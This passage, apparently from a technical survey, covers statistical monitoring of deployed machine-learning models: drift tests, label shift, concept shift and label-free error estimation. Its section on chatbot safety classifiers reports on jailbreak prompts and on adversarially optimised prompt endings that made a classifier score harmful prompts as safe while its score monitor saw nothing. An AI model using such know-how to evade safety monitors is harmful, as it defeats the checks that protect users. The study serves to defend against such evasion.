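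The operator can also keep the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm below 5% by giving later tests smaller and smaller shares of that 5%. Shekhar and Ramdas note that the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the delay has no upper limit.

The table below compares these options for a rise from 10% to 15% after a normal year. It uses the same idealised bet as before and leaves out label delay.

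| When betting starts | False-alarm guarantee | Average labels from change to alarm | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the change (impossible in practice) | 5% chance of ever raising one | 260 | 13 |
| Only at launch | 5% chance of ever raising one | 6,760 | 338 |
| At every label, same threshold | At least a year on average | 740 or fewer | 37 |
| At every label, rising threshold | 5% chance of ever raising one | 1,750 or fewer | 88 |

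For a monitor that will run for years, an occasional false alarm may be better than another 51 days with a worse model if an alarm only means re-reading a few hundred scans, but perhaps not if it means withdrawing a diagnostic tool from a hospital.

### What the error rate hides

A test of the error rate is designed not to flag benign shifts. This prevents many unnecessary alarms, but the operator may not notice a change in the data until it causes harm.

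The overall error rate may barely change when a model gets worse on a small group. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% only for a group that accounts for 5% of cases, the overall rate rises to 10.25%. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 90,000 labels, or more than 12 years at 20 labels a day.

Testing the group separately is much faster, but it still takes 253 days at 20 labels a day. The test needs 253 labels from the group, and only one in 20 random labels comes from it, so the operator has to collect about 5,060 labels.

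An operator who doesn't know which group will be affected has to test several. With 20 groups of equal size, a Bonferroni correction reduces the false-alarm rate of each test from 5% to 0.25%. Each group then needs about 522 labels, which take 522 days to arrive. A severe failure takes far fewer labels to detect. If the error rate in one known group jumps from 10% to 60%, six labels from that group, which arrive in about six days, give 82% power.

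*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper by Dolin, Li and colleagues, suggests a test between these two extremes. It tests the joint distribution of the patient's features and whether each prediction was right. Like the test of every cell described earlier, this can reveal a local failure even when the overall error rate stays the same. But because it includes the features, it can also raise an alarm when the mix of patients changes, even if the model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient.

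Dolin and colleagues also propose searching for the group, of at least a minimum size, whose performance has fallen most. This search will nearly always find a group that appears to have got worse, because the error rates of small groups vary a lot by chance. The operator would need to confirm the result on labels not used in the search.

### The case for formal testing in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should base monitoring on tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after deployment. Existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients. To use a formal test, the operator must state in advance how large a decline is acceptable and how often false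 alarms may occur, so a regulator can check both.

A test of performance can check whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance since deployment, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test does, or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. Using a fixed minimum avoids the uncertainty in the reference risk, but a model that started well above the minimum can get considerably worse without triggering an alarm.

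Their proposal tests performance only after another test has found a change in the data, which is a weakness when labels are scarce. A joint-distribution test may need more labels than the performance test that follows it. In the running example, it takes 37 days of labelling, while a direct test of the error rate takes 13. An operator who waits for the first test could miss a decline that the second would have caught.

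The tests they list also compare two fixed samples of independent cases. A hospital that repeats them as data accumulate will get false alarms more often than the stated rate, unless it corrects for repeated testing or uses an anytime-valid method.

Dolin and colleagues also suggest that a performance test can show that a model is still performing well. But when labels are few, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of good performance. To show that performance is good, the operator has to make unacceptable performance the null hypothesis and collect enough evidence to reject it. Showing that a model's 10% error rate is below 15%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 282 labels. Timans and colleagues describe an anytime-valid version of this reversed test, but its conclusion holds for the future only if the distribution stays the same.

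#### Alternatives to two-sample tests

Dolin and colleagues consider three alternatives. Continual learning updates the model as new data arrive, so it can respond quickly, but it needs frequent labels and makes it hard to trace a decision to a model version. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal martingales accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that the order of cases carries no information. Dolin and colleagues object that medical data violate this hypothesis even in normal operation, for example because cases from the same site are related. The objection is fair, but such correlations also violate the independence assumption of their own tests.

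Podkopaev and Ramdas provide experimental evidence against using conformal martingales to detect harmful shifts. The martingales missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the cases were consistent with one another even though the model performed badly on them. When 100 normal cases came before the shift, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They also behaved similarly under a slow harmful drift and a slow benign one.

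Cobb and Van Looveren raise two objections that also apply to tests of the error rate. The first is that a loose bound on false alarms can leave a detector with a false-alarm rate far below the one the operator chose, and so with less power to detect a shift than it would have at the chosen rate. In some of their experiments, a detector that applied an ordinary threshold to overlapping windows had an actual false-alarm rate orders of magnitude below the bound.

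Second, a model's performance may vary in expected ways. An animal classifier might always make more mistakes at night, so even a test of the error rate could raise an alarm every night. Comparing each night only with earlier nights avoids this but leaves fewer labels for each comparison.

All these performance tests need true labels. Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs fewer because it also uses unlabelled cases, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to test the running risk without any.

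## Monitoring only inputs and predictions

Input-only monitoring checks for changes in inputs and predictions, both of which the operator in the running example has for every case on the same day. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 academic works and 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that operators use changes in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance because true labels are often unavailable while a model is running.

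This kind of proxy is useful only if the inputs change when the model gets worse and mostly stay the same when it doesn't, and both conditions can fail.

### Quantities to test

The simplest approach is to test each input feature separately, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for income and a chi-square test for job type. An alarm identifies the feature that changed, which makes the cause easier to find. But these tests miss changes in the relationships between features. If older applicants used to earn more and no longer do, the distributions of age and income can each stay the same.

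For images and text, features such as pixels mean little by themselves. A neural network converts each input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, before it produces a prediction. Inputs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so an operator can run a kernel test on the embeddings instead of the raw inputs.

The operator can also test the model's output, either the predicted class or the full list of class probabilities. The probabilities show whether the model has become less certain even if it still picks the same class.

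*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a method that uses only the model's confidence. It calculates from reference data what share of cases should exceed certain confidence thresholds if the distribution stays the same, with a margin for chance. It then counts how many recent cases exceed each threshold. If 90% of cases normally have a confidence above 0.7, and only 80% of the latest 1,000 do, the gap is about ten standard deviations. In experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method performed at least as well as the best alternatives and took about 100,000 times less computing time because it didn't have to reread the reference data for each test.

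Reducing the input to a few numbers makes the test more powerful against changes that affect those numbers, but discards all other information. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that we should assume that a summary built for the model's task discards any information that didn't help separate the classes in the original data. Suppose a skin-lesion model learned to ignore colour, and a new type of lesion differs from harmless ones only in colour. The model gets the new cases wrong, but its predictions look normal.

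### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a test on the model's predicted classes will detect any label shift. They call the method black-box shift detection because it uses only the model's outputs.

The proof starts from an identity. The probability that the model predicts class i is

P(f(X) = i) = Σⱼ P(f(X) = i | Y = j) · P(Y = j)

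Under label shift, P(X | Y) stays the same. The prediction f(X) depends only on X, so P(f(X) = i | Y = j) stays the same too. Any change in how often the model predicts each class must therefore come from a change in P(Y).

For example, suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 5% of those who don't. If a share π of patients have it, the model flags

0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.85π

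of all patients. This is 9.25% when 5% of patients are ill and 22% when 20% are. The operator can also solve the equation for π to estimate how common the disease has become, without a single new diagnosis.

The method requires three conditions:

1. The change is a label shift.
2. Every class that occurs in the later data also occurs in the reference data. Otherwise the operator can't know how the model responds to it.
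3. The confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. This means that different class frequencies always produce different prediction frequencies.

With two classes, the third condition requires only that the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. If it flagged 30% of both groups, it would flag 30% of all patients no matter how many were ill. The model doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased, although Lipton and colleagues found that the test gained power as they trained the classifier longer. With more classes, even an accurate model can fail this condition. If it responds the same way to two rare diseases, one could replace the other without changing the predictions. The operator can check the condition on reference data. If the model fails because a class is so rare that it never predicts it, the operator may be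 able to fix this by using the model's probabilities instead of its chosen classes.

A prediction is less informative than a label, but there are many more predictions. Suppose the share of ill patients rises from 5% to 7%, so the share that the model flags rises from 9.25% to 10.95%. Detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 1,890 predictions or about 820 labels, by the earlier formula for the error rate. At the rates in the running example, the predictions arrive in two days, while the labels take 41 days to collect and another 60 to arrive.

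The result depends heavily on the label shift assumption. Suppose the share of patients with the disease rises from 5% to 10%, but a new variant has different symptoms, so the model now catches only 47.5% of cases. It still flags 9.25% of all patients, so a test on the predicted classes detects no change, even though the model now misses the disease in 5.25% of all patients, up from 0.5%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption that P(X | Y) is unchanged. The operator estimates the new class frequencies, weights the reference cases to match them, and tests whether the weighted inputs resemble the new ones. This could reveal the new variant if it changed the inputs enough. But a good match doesn't prove the assumption. In pure concept shift, the distributions of inputs and predictions stay the same, so the method estimates no change in class frequencies and the reference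 inputs still match the new ones.

### How many inputs it takes to detect a shift

*Failing Loudly*, an influential early benchmark, compared input-only tests on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits, one of photographs. It altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, removing part of one class, or making tiny adversarial changes that mislead a classifier. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. Each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and used 10 to 10,000 of the later images. The table shows, for some of the tests, the share of shifts each detected, averaged over all alterations.

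| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Features from an untrained network, with a kernel test | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

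The test on class probabilities performed best overall, even though most of these alterations violate the label shift assumption. A test on only the predicted class was much less effective, because an alteration can lower the model's confidence without changing the predicted class.

These averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With 100 images, the test on class probabilities detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 10,000, it detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. Removing part of one class, which is a label shift, was hard to detect. The detection rate was 7% with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Each figure for a single type of shift comes from only 30 comparisons, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

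Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of this benchmark in 2026, running a test on single pixels, a test on random projections and an exact kernel test. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the test, and by at most 14 points. This is good evidence that the original measurements for those tests were sound. However, they didn't repeat the test on class probabilities, so their work doesn't confirm the benchmark's main finding.

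These results depended heavily on the data. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined change in image and class frequencies on the digits, but only about 60% on the photographs. The share of altered images also mattered: the median p-value of the single-pixel test fell below 5% with 50 images when noise affected all of them, but this took 10,000 images when noise affected a tenth.

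Adversarial changes show most clearly that detection depends on what the test compares. On the photographs, the two Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected none of these shifts and the kernel test detected 7%, because the attack hardly alters the pixels. In the original benchmark, the test on class probabilities detected 83% of them across both image collections, which implies at least two-thirds on the photographs. The attack is designed to change the model's predictions, so monitoring them is a good way to detect it.

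### Why input-only tests cannot detect pure concept shift

A short proof shows that no input-only test can detect pure concept shift better than chance.

Let D be all the data the test uses. It includes the reference data, n later inputs, and anything computed from those inputs, such as predictions, confidence scores or embeddings. Let A be the set of values of D for which the test raises an alarm.

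1. If nothing has changed, the later inputs follow P(X).
2. In pure concept shift, the later inputs also follow P(X), by definition.
3. The reference data come from before the change, so they have the same distribution in both cases. Everything else in D is computed from the later inputs by the same rule in both cases. D therefore has the same distribution whether or not the shift has happened.
4. It follows that

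power = P(D in A | concept shift) = P(D in A | no change) = false-alarm rate

The argument holds for any n, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 5% power with a thousand inputs or a billion. A better test statistic or a larger neural network doesn't help, since its output is computed from the same inputs. When inputs in a stream depend on earlier ones, this holds only if the whole sequence has the same distribution as before. The argument explains why the single-feature tests failed on Pullu and colleagues' artificial streams wherever the input distribution stayed constant.

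Cobb and Van Looveren accept this limit, but argue that operators should usually assume the inputs have changed as well, unless they have a reason to believe otherwise. This is plausible. A recession changes both how likely a given applicant is to default and who applies for a loan. But the assumption doesn't guarantee that the change in the inputs is large enough to detect. The power of any input-only test is at most

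false-alarm rate + √(n · KL(X) / 2)

where KL(X) is the divergence between the old and new distributions of a single input, and the n inputs are independent. This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently any event can behave under two distributions that are close together.

Suppose the complete reversal in the lending example comes with a rise in the share of salaried applicants from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 applicants, the bound limits the power to 37%, and a one-sided test of the salaried share has a power of only about 16%. To reach 80% power, the lender would need about 15,500 applicants, which would take more than two weeks at 1,000 a day. One labelled case would reveal the reversal. If the salaried share instead rose to 60% and the relation between job and repayment stayed the same, the input test would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. The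 chance of an alarm depends on how much the inputs have changed, which can be unrelated to how many more mistakes the model makes.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Larger samples make alarms about harmless shifts more common. If the salaried share rises from 50% to 51% and nothing else changes, a one-sided test on a month's 30,000 applicants has about a 97% chance of raising an alarm. The alarm correctly detects a change, but the lender has no reason to act on it.

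*Failing Loudly* describes two shifts that its tests detected but that didn't harm the model's performance. The first was between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had generally treated as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a comparison of the sixes in the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The second was in photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference images showed each object from angles between 0° and 175°, and the later ones from 180° to 355°.

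To separate harmful from harmless shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, picked the images it most confidently identified as new, and compared the model's predictions on those with the true labels. They report that this required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample. This check is a sensible follow-up to an alarm, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases, which can differ from accuracy on all cases. If the model fails on strange images that make up 1% of the total, the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point.

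An input alarm is also less useful when harmless changes are common. Suppose an operator tests the inputs every week, and in a year two weeks have a harmful change, ten have a harmless one and 40 have none. A test with 90% power against either type of change and a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 13 alarms, only about two of them for harmful changes. Removing every alarm caused by chance would still leave about 11, nine of them for harmless changes.

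Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of how information about the wider system can help with monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*. They cite practitioners' reports that many shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift. They also describe alert fatigue caused by too many alarms from poorly set thresholds and two-sample tests. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and case studies, which show that the problem exists but can't reliably show what share of alarms are harmless.

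Operators can reduce alarms about harmless changes by specifying which changes the test should allow. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a method that tests whether inputs have changed by more than a chosen context variable can explain. For the skin-lesion model, this variable could be the patient's age, so a morning with many older patients wouldn't trigger an alarm, but a faulty camera could. The operator has to be confident that the permitted change is harmless. If the model is less accurate for older patients, a lasting rise in their share would increase its error rate, but the test wouldn't raise an alarm.

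If the operator knows that a model performs badly on certain inputs, they can instead test whether those inputs have become more common. An alarm from this test is more closely connected to risk, but the test assumes that P(Y | X) hasn't changed.

### What practitioners monitor

Naveed and colleagues group the main targets of monitoring into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Technical targets such as drift and performance get much more attention and have more mature tools than responsible use.

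The review's terminology can be misleading. It uses "label drift" to mean a change in the model's predictions, which can happen without any change in the true labels. It also describes concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and predictions. That relation can't change for a fixed model, so an operator who tested for drift by that definition would never detect concept shift.

Leest and colleagues report that organisations often rely on rules based on an engineer's judgement, such as raising an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Engineers may record the reasons for these rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them. Such a rule has no stated false-alarm rate, but unlike a significance test, it doesn't start flagging smaller changes as the number of customers grows.

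One example is a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale that has changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. The page-visit data could also be corrupt because someone changed the database format, in which case an engineer needs to repair it. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check other records, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to find the cause.

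Input-only monitoring is most useful for detecting corrupted data. If a software update starts recording income in cents instead of dollars, the inputs change drastically on the first day, and a simple range check will detect it. The fault is clear without labels, and waiting 60 days for them would add thousands of bad predictions.

### Safety classifiers as a test case

Companies use safety classifiers to screen messages to and from chatbots for harmful content. True labels rarely arrive in real time, because someone has to read each message. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), Jun Wen Leong tests whether the classifiers' scores can reveal a shift. Each score is the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe.

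The main experiment used four classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other collections, most of them harmful. The collections included reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish, and known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold using streams of harmless prompts.

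The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as successful because the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The other 106 failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average, but this varied greatly between classifiers. With DeBERTa, the monitor detected reworded requests after about 28 prompts. With Llama Guard, it took about 70 for the same requests and 94 for those in Singlish.

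As Leong says, these results don't show that the monitor can detect a decline in accuracy. The streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores of a perfectly accurate classifier would have risen too. As with the pneumonia classifier that suddenly flags 5% of patients, the alarm can mean that the model is working well on unusual traffic. In one of the five conditions, the software cut long texts after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts, but the monitor still raised alarms.

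A smaller experiment tested a real failure. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with endings that an algorithm had optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The software had cut off the ending of four prompts, but the other 18 had an average score of about 0.01, similar to ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard gave the same prompts much higher scores, and its monitor detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are too few to estimate detection rates reliably, but DeBERTa's monitor clearly failed because the attack changed the inputs while making the scores look normal.

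In *Failing Loudly*, by contrast, the adversarial attack altered the overall pattern of predictions, and the model's outputs were the best place to detect it. Here, the attack moved every score towards the value that harmless prompts normally have, so a monitor that uses only that score is weakest when the classifier mistakes harmful prompts for harmless ones. A second classifier or a test on embeddings could help. In a separate experiment with three types of shift, a kernel test on embeddings detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window of 100 prompts, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 10%.

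A shift that affects only some of the traffic is harder to detect. In a simulation for DeBERTa, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test didn't reach 80% power until harmful prompts made up 20% of the stream. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same power at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Leong drew the scores from a fitted bell curve and started each test at the moment of the change, so the tests would probably perform worse in practice.

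Ordinary variety in traffic also caused false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The cumulative-sum test's false-alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, so its advantage in detecting small shifts may not hold on realistic traffic.

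Recalibrating in this way makes the monitor treat the mixed traffic as normal, whether or not the classifier classifies it accurately. Before the test, Leong removed all prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. If those prompts were harmless, DeBERTa misclassified most of the creative writing, and an alarm about a rise in such prompts would have been useful.

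Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor an estimate of whether each safety decision is correct, instead of the safety score. They simulated ten attack campaigns, each using a category of harm left out of the estimator's training, and detected all ten. This estimate is closer to what the operator wants to know, but it also comes from the inputs and the classifier's outputs, so the proof still applies. If a common, innocent phrase became code for something harmful and people used it as often as before, neither the scores nor the estimates would change.

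## Estimating failure without any labels

Detecting a shift in the inputs does not show whether the model now makes more mistakes. Several methods try to estimate this without waiting for new labels, using only labelled reference data and unlabelled later inputs. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) stresses that this is feasible only with additional constraints on the shift. The methods differ mainly in which constraint they assume.

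### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A calibrated model is right on 95% of the cases in which its confidence is 95%. If the model is calibrated on the later data, the operator can estimate its error rate as

estimated error rate = average of (1 − confidence)

Many models are overconfident, so *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) uses reference labels to correct their confidence scores. It sorts reference cases into bins by confidence and records the share of correct predictions in each bin. It assigns each later case the accuracy of its bin, then averages these values to estimate the model's accuracy on the later cases.

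Suppose the model in the running example has a confidence of 95% on 80% of cases. On the other 20%, its confidence ranges evenly from 50% to 90%. If it is calibrated, its error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

One day the share of uncertain cases doubles, but the same input still leads to the same outcome as often as before. The estimate becomes

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

This is correct, and the operator has it the same day instead of on day 73.

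*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence threshold instead. Its method, ATC, sets the threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. This means there are as many correct predictions below the threshold as mistakes above it. The share of later cases that fall below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for those cases.

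In the example, the threshold is 70% because half of the uncertain cases, or 10% of all cases, fall below it. After the shift, 20% of cases fall below it, so ATC estimates an error rate of 20% when the true rate is 15%. The estimate is too high because the share of correct predictions below the threshold (12% of all cases) no longer equals the share of mistakes above it (7%). Garg and colleagues expect useful estimates only if the threshold transfers to the new data, and here it doesn't, even though the model is calibrated and the shift is a covariate shift.

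Binning can also fail under covariate shift. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its prediction for every photo in a set, half taken by day and half at night, and is right on 99% of the day photos and 81% of the night photos. If only night photos remain, the estimated accuracy stays at 90% while the actual accuracy falls to 81%. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* tries to prevent this by resampling the reference data to match the later data in features as well as confidence.

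Concept shift breaks all of these estimates. If the error rate on confident cases in the original mix rises from 5% to 11.25% while the inputs stay the same, the true error rate rises to 15%, but every estimate stays at 10%. The estimate can also move in the wrong direction. If the share of uncertain cases halves to 10% and the error rate on confident cases rises to 15%, the binned estimate falls from 10% to 7.5% while the true rate rises to 16.5%.

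Label shift is a problem too, because it usually changes P(Y | X). In the flu example, a fever means a 30% chance of flu when 5% of patients have it. A model that uses only fever would predict "no flu" for everyone and be wrong 5% of the time. When the share with flu rises to 20%, the share with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%. An operator who assumes covariate shift would estimate an error rate of about 8%, while one who assumes label shift would use the same data and get 20%, which is correct. Much of the field still assumes covariate shift, including *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which studies image classifiers.

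### When the outcome and a few features change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a less restrictive assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the label and a few features, X_I, to change together in any way, as long as

P(other features | X_I, Y)

stays the same. With no shifted features, this is label shift. It also includes covariate shifts that involve only a few features.

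The paper's example is a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after launch, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others. Within each state, the group that leaves otherwise has the same characteristics as before, and so does the group that stays.

Suppose 60% of leavers and 20% of other customers complain beforehand. If a share π of a state's customers leave, the share who complain is

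0.2 + 0.4π

Two states have the same number of customers. Originally, 10% of customers in each state leave, so 24% complain. Later, complaints rise to 32% in state A and fall to 22% in state B. Solving for π, the share of customers who leave, gives 30% in A and 5% in B. If the model misses half of all leavers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its overall error rate rises from 9.5% to about 12.9%.

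This calculation assumes that the company knows which feature to treat separately. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, has to find it:

1. Give each reference case a weight that depends only on its label and a small number of features.
2. Choose the features and weights that make the reference inputs most similar to the later inputs.
3. Compute the model's error rate on the weighted reference cases.
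4. Report the chosen features as the explanation for the change.

The version for continuous features also needs P(Y | X) in the reference data, which the deployed model can supply. Errors in the model's probabilities can therefore affect the estimate of its own performance.

As with black-box shift detection, the answer is unique only if the unshifted features carry enough information about the label. Here, that must hold even when the operator is unsure which features have shifted. If customers in state A might have become quicker to complain, the rise to 32% no longer shows that more are leaving. The operator then needs other features, such as hours of use, that still differ between customers who leave and those who stay.

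Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on every set of features that could explain the shift. Once that set and the features that truly shifted are removed, the remaining features must have linearly independent distributions across the labels. With two classes, this means the remaining features must still separate leavers from others to some degree. For the condition to hold in general, the operator has to allow fewer than half of the features to shift.

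A wrong assumption can hide a serious failure. Suppose 30% of customers in state A now leave, but only a third of leavers complain. The share of customers who complain stays at 24%, so the company concludes that 10% are still leaving.

On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. This is the best result, so an operator can't use it to predict how much improvement to expect. Like the confidence methods, SEES can't detect pure concept shift.

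### Disagreement among equally good models

Many models can fit the same reference data equally well. If they disagree on new inputs, some of them must be wrong, and the reference data give no reason to trust the deployed model more than the others.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan built an earlier test, Detectron, on this idea. It trains models to disagree with the deployed model on a batch of new inputs while agreeing with it on the training data. If disagreement is easier to achieve on the new inputs than on fresh reference inputs, that is evidence of a harmful shift. Each run requires further model training, which takes a lot of computation, and access to the training data, which can conflict with privacy rules.

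Nguyen, Shui and colleagues avoid both in D3M, the method they present in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. D3M works as follows:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of a single set of scores. The average gives the deployed model's prediction.
2. Draw a batch of m held-out reference inputs. Sample K alternative sets of answers from the last layer, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model's predictions.
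3. Repeat this for many batches to learn what the highest rate normally looks like.
4. In deployment, compute the same quantity for m new inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the normal values, for example the top 10%.

No step after training needs the training data, and monitoring only requires running the model.

D3M is closer to a confidence test than its description suggests. It samples an answer for each input separately from the model's softened probabilities, so the sampled answers disagree with the model's predictions more often when the predicted classes have lower probabilities. In a batch of 50 inputs where each predicted class has a probability of 90%, the highest number of disagreements over 100 sets of sampled answers is typically about 11. At a probability of 80%, it is about 17. The count stays low if the model is confidently wrong on the new inputs.

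#### What the D3M guarantees cover

The guarantees apply to an idealised version that can search every model with a low error rate on the reference distribution. Its false-alarm rate for a batch is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(d − n · ε₀²))

where n is the number of labelled training cases, d measures how flexible the class of models is, and ε₀ is a safety margin on the measured error of the alternatives. The extra term becomes small only when n is well above d/ε₀². A linear classifier with 20 features has a d of 21, so a margin of one percentage point requires more than 210,000 training cases. For a large neural network the bound may be useless.

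There is also a bound on missed failures. Let ε be the model's reference error rate and ξ the largest rise in disagreement for any single alternative. If the highest disagreement rate is greater on new inputs than on old ones, the test detects the shift with a probability of about 1 − β, given on the order of

(d_p + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε)²

new inputs, where d_p is the flexibility of the models that fit the reference data. This is meaningful only if ξ is greater than 2ε, or 20 percentage points for the model in the running example.

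A smaller rise can go undetected no matter how many inputs the operator collects. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the deployed model on none of the reference inputs and 15% of the new ones, while another disagrees on 20% of the reference inputs and 10% of the new ones. The highest disagreement rate falls from 20% to 15%, so no alarm is raised. Nguyen and colleagues prove that detection is poor in such cases and recommend a more accurate base model, which leaves less room for disagreement on reference data.

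Under both bounds, a shift is harmful if some alternative model disagrees with the deployed one more than before, which is different from a rise in the error rate. If P(Y | X) is unchanged and the true labeling rule is among the candidate models, a rise in error implies such a disagreement, but the converse is doubtful. A deployed model could be right about every cartoon while an alternative that fits the photographs equally well is wrong. An alarm about the cartoons would not be false under the D3M definition, even though the deployed model's performance has not declined.

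The paper includes a lemma meant to close this gap, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between old and new inputs. Disagreement is such an event, so its rate cannot rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition.

#### How often D3M detects a shift

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17). All three shifts were known to make the model perform worse. The tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

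| Data | New inputs | D3M | Detectron | Black-box shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M performed about as well as Detectron with much less computation, but its results varied more. On the heart data, its detection rate with 20 inputs was only 25%, lower than with 10, and with 50 inputs the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. These experiments contain no harmless shifts, so a test that flags any change in the inputs can score well. A classifier trained to tell old heart records from new ones detected 98% of the shifts with 50 inputs, more than either disagreement method.

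One test of D3M used hospital records with a harmless shift. A model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy over the following years. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the tests it was compared with. When the researchers instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and every method detected the change. The first result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one kind of harmless shift.

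### Monitoring predicted errors over time

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the running risk. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the monitor uses them only to flag inputs where the error is likely to be high.

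Using labelled reference data, the researchers choose the threshold for flagging so that at most about 20% of flagged cases have a low error. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases. For a classifier with errors of 0 or 1, the logic is

P(wrong) ≥ P(flagged and wrong) = P(flagged) − P(flagged but right)

The operator doesn't know the share of deployment cases that are flagged but right, so the method uses its reference value. The resulting lower bound on the error rate is valid if the running share in deployment has not risen above that value. The method then compares this bound with the reference error rate, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

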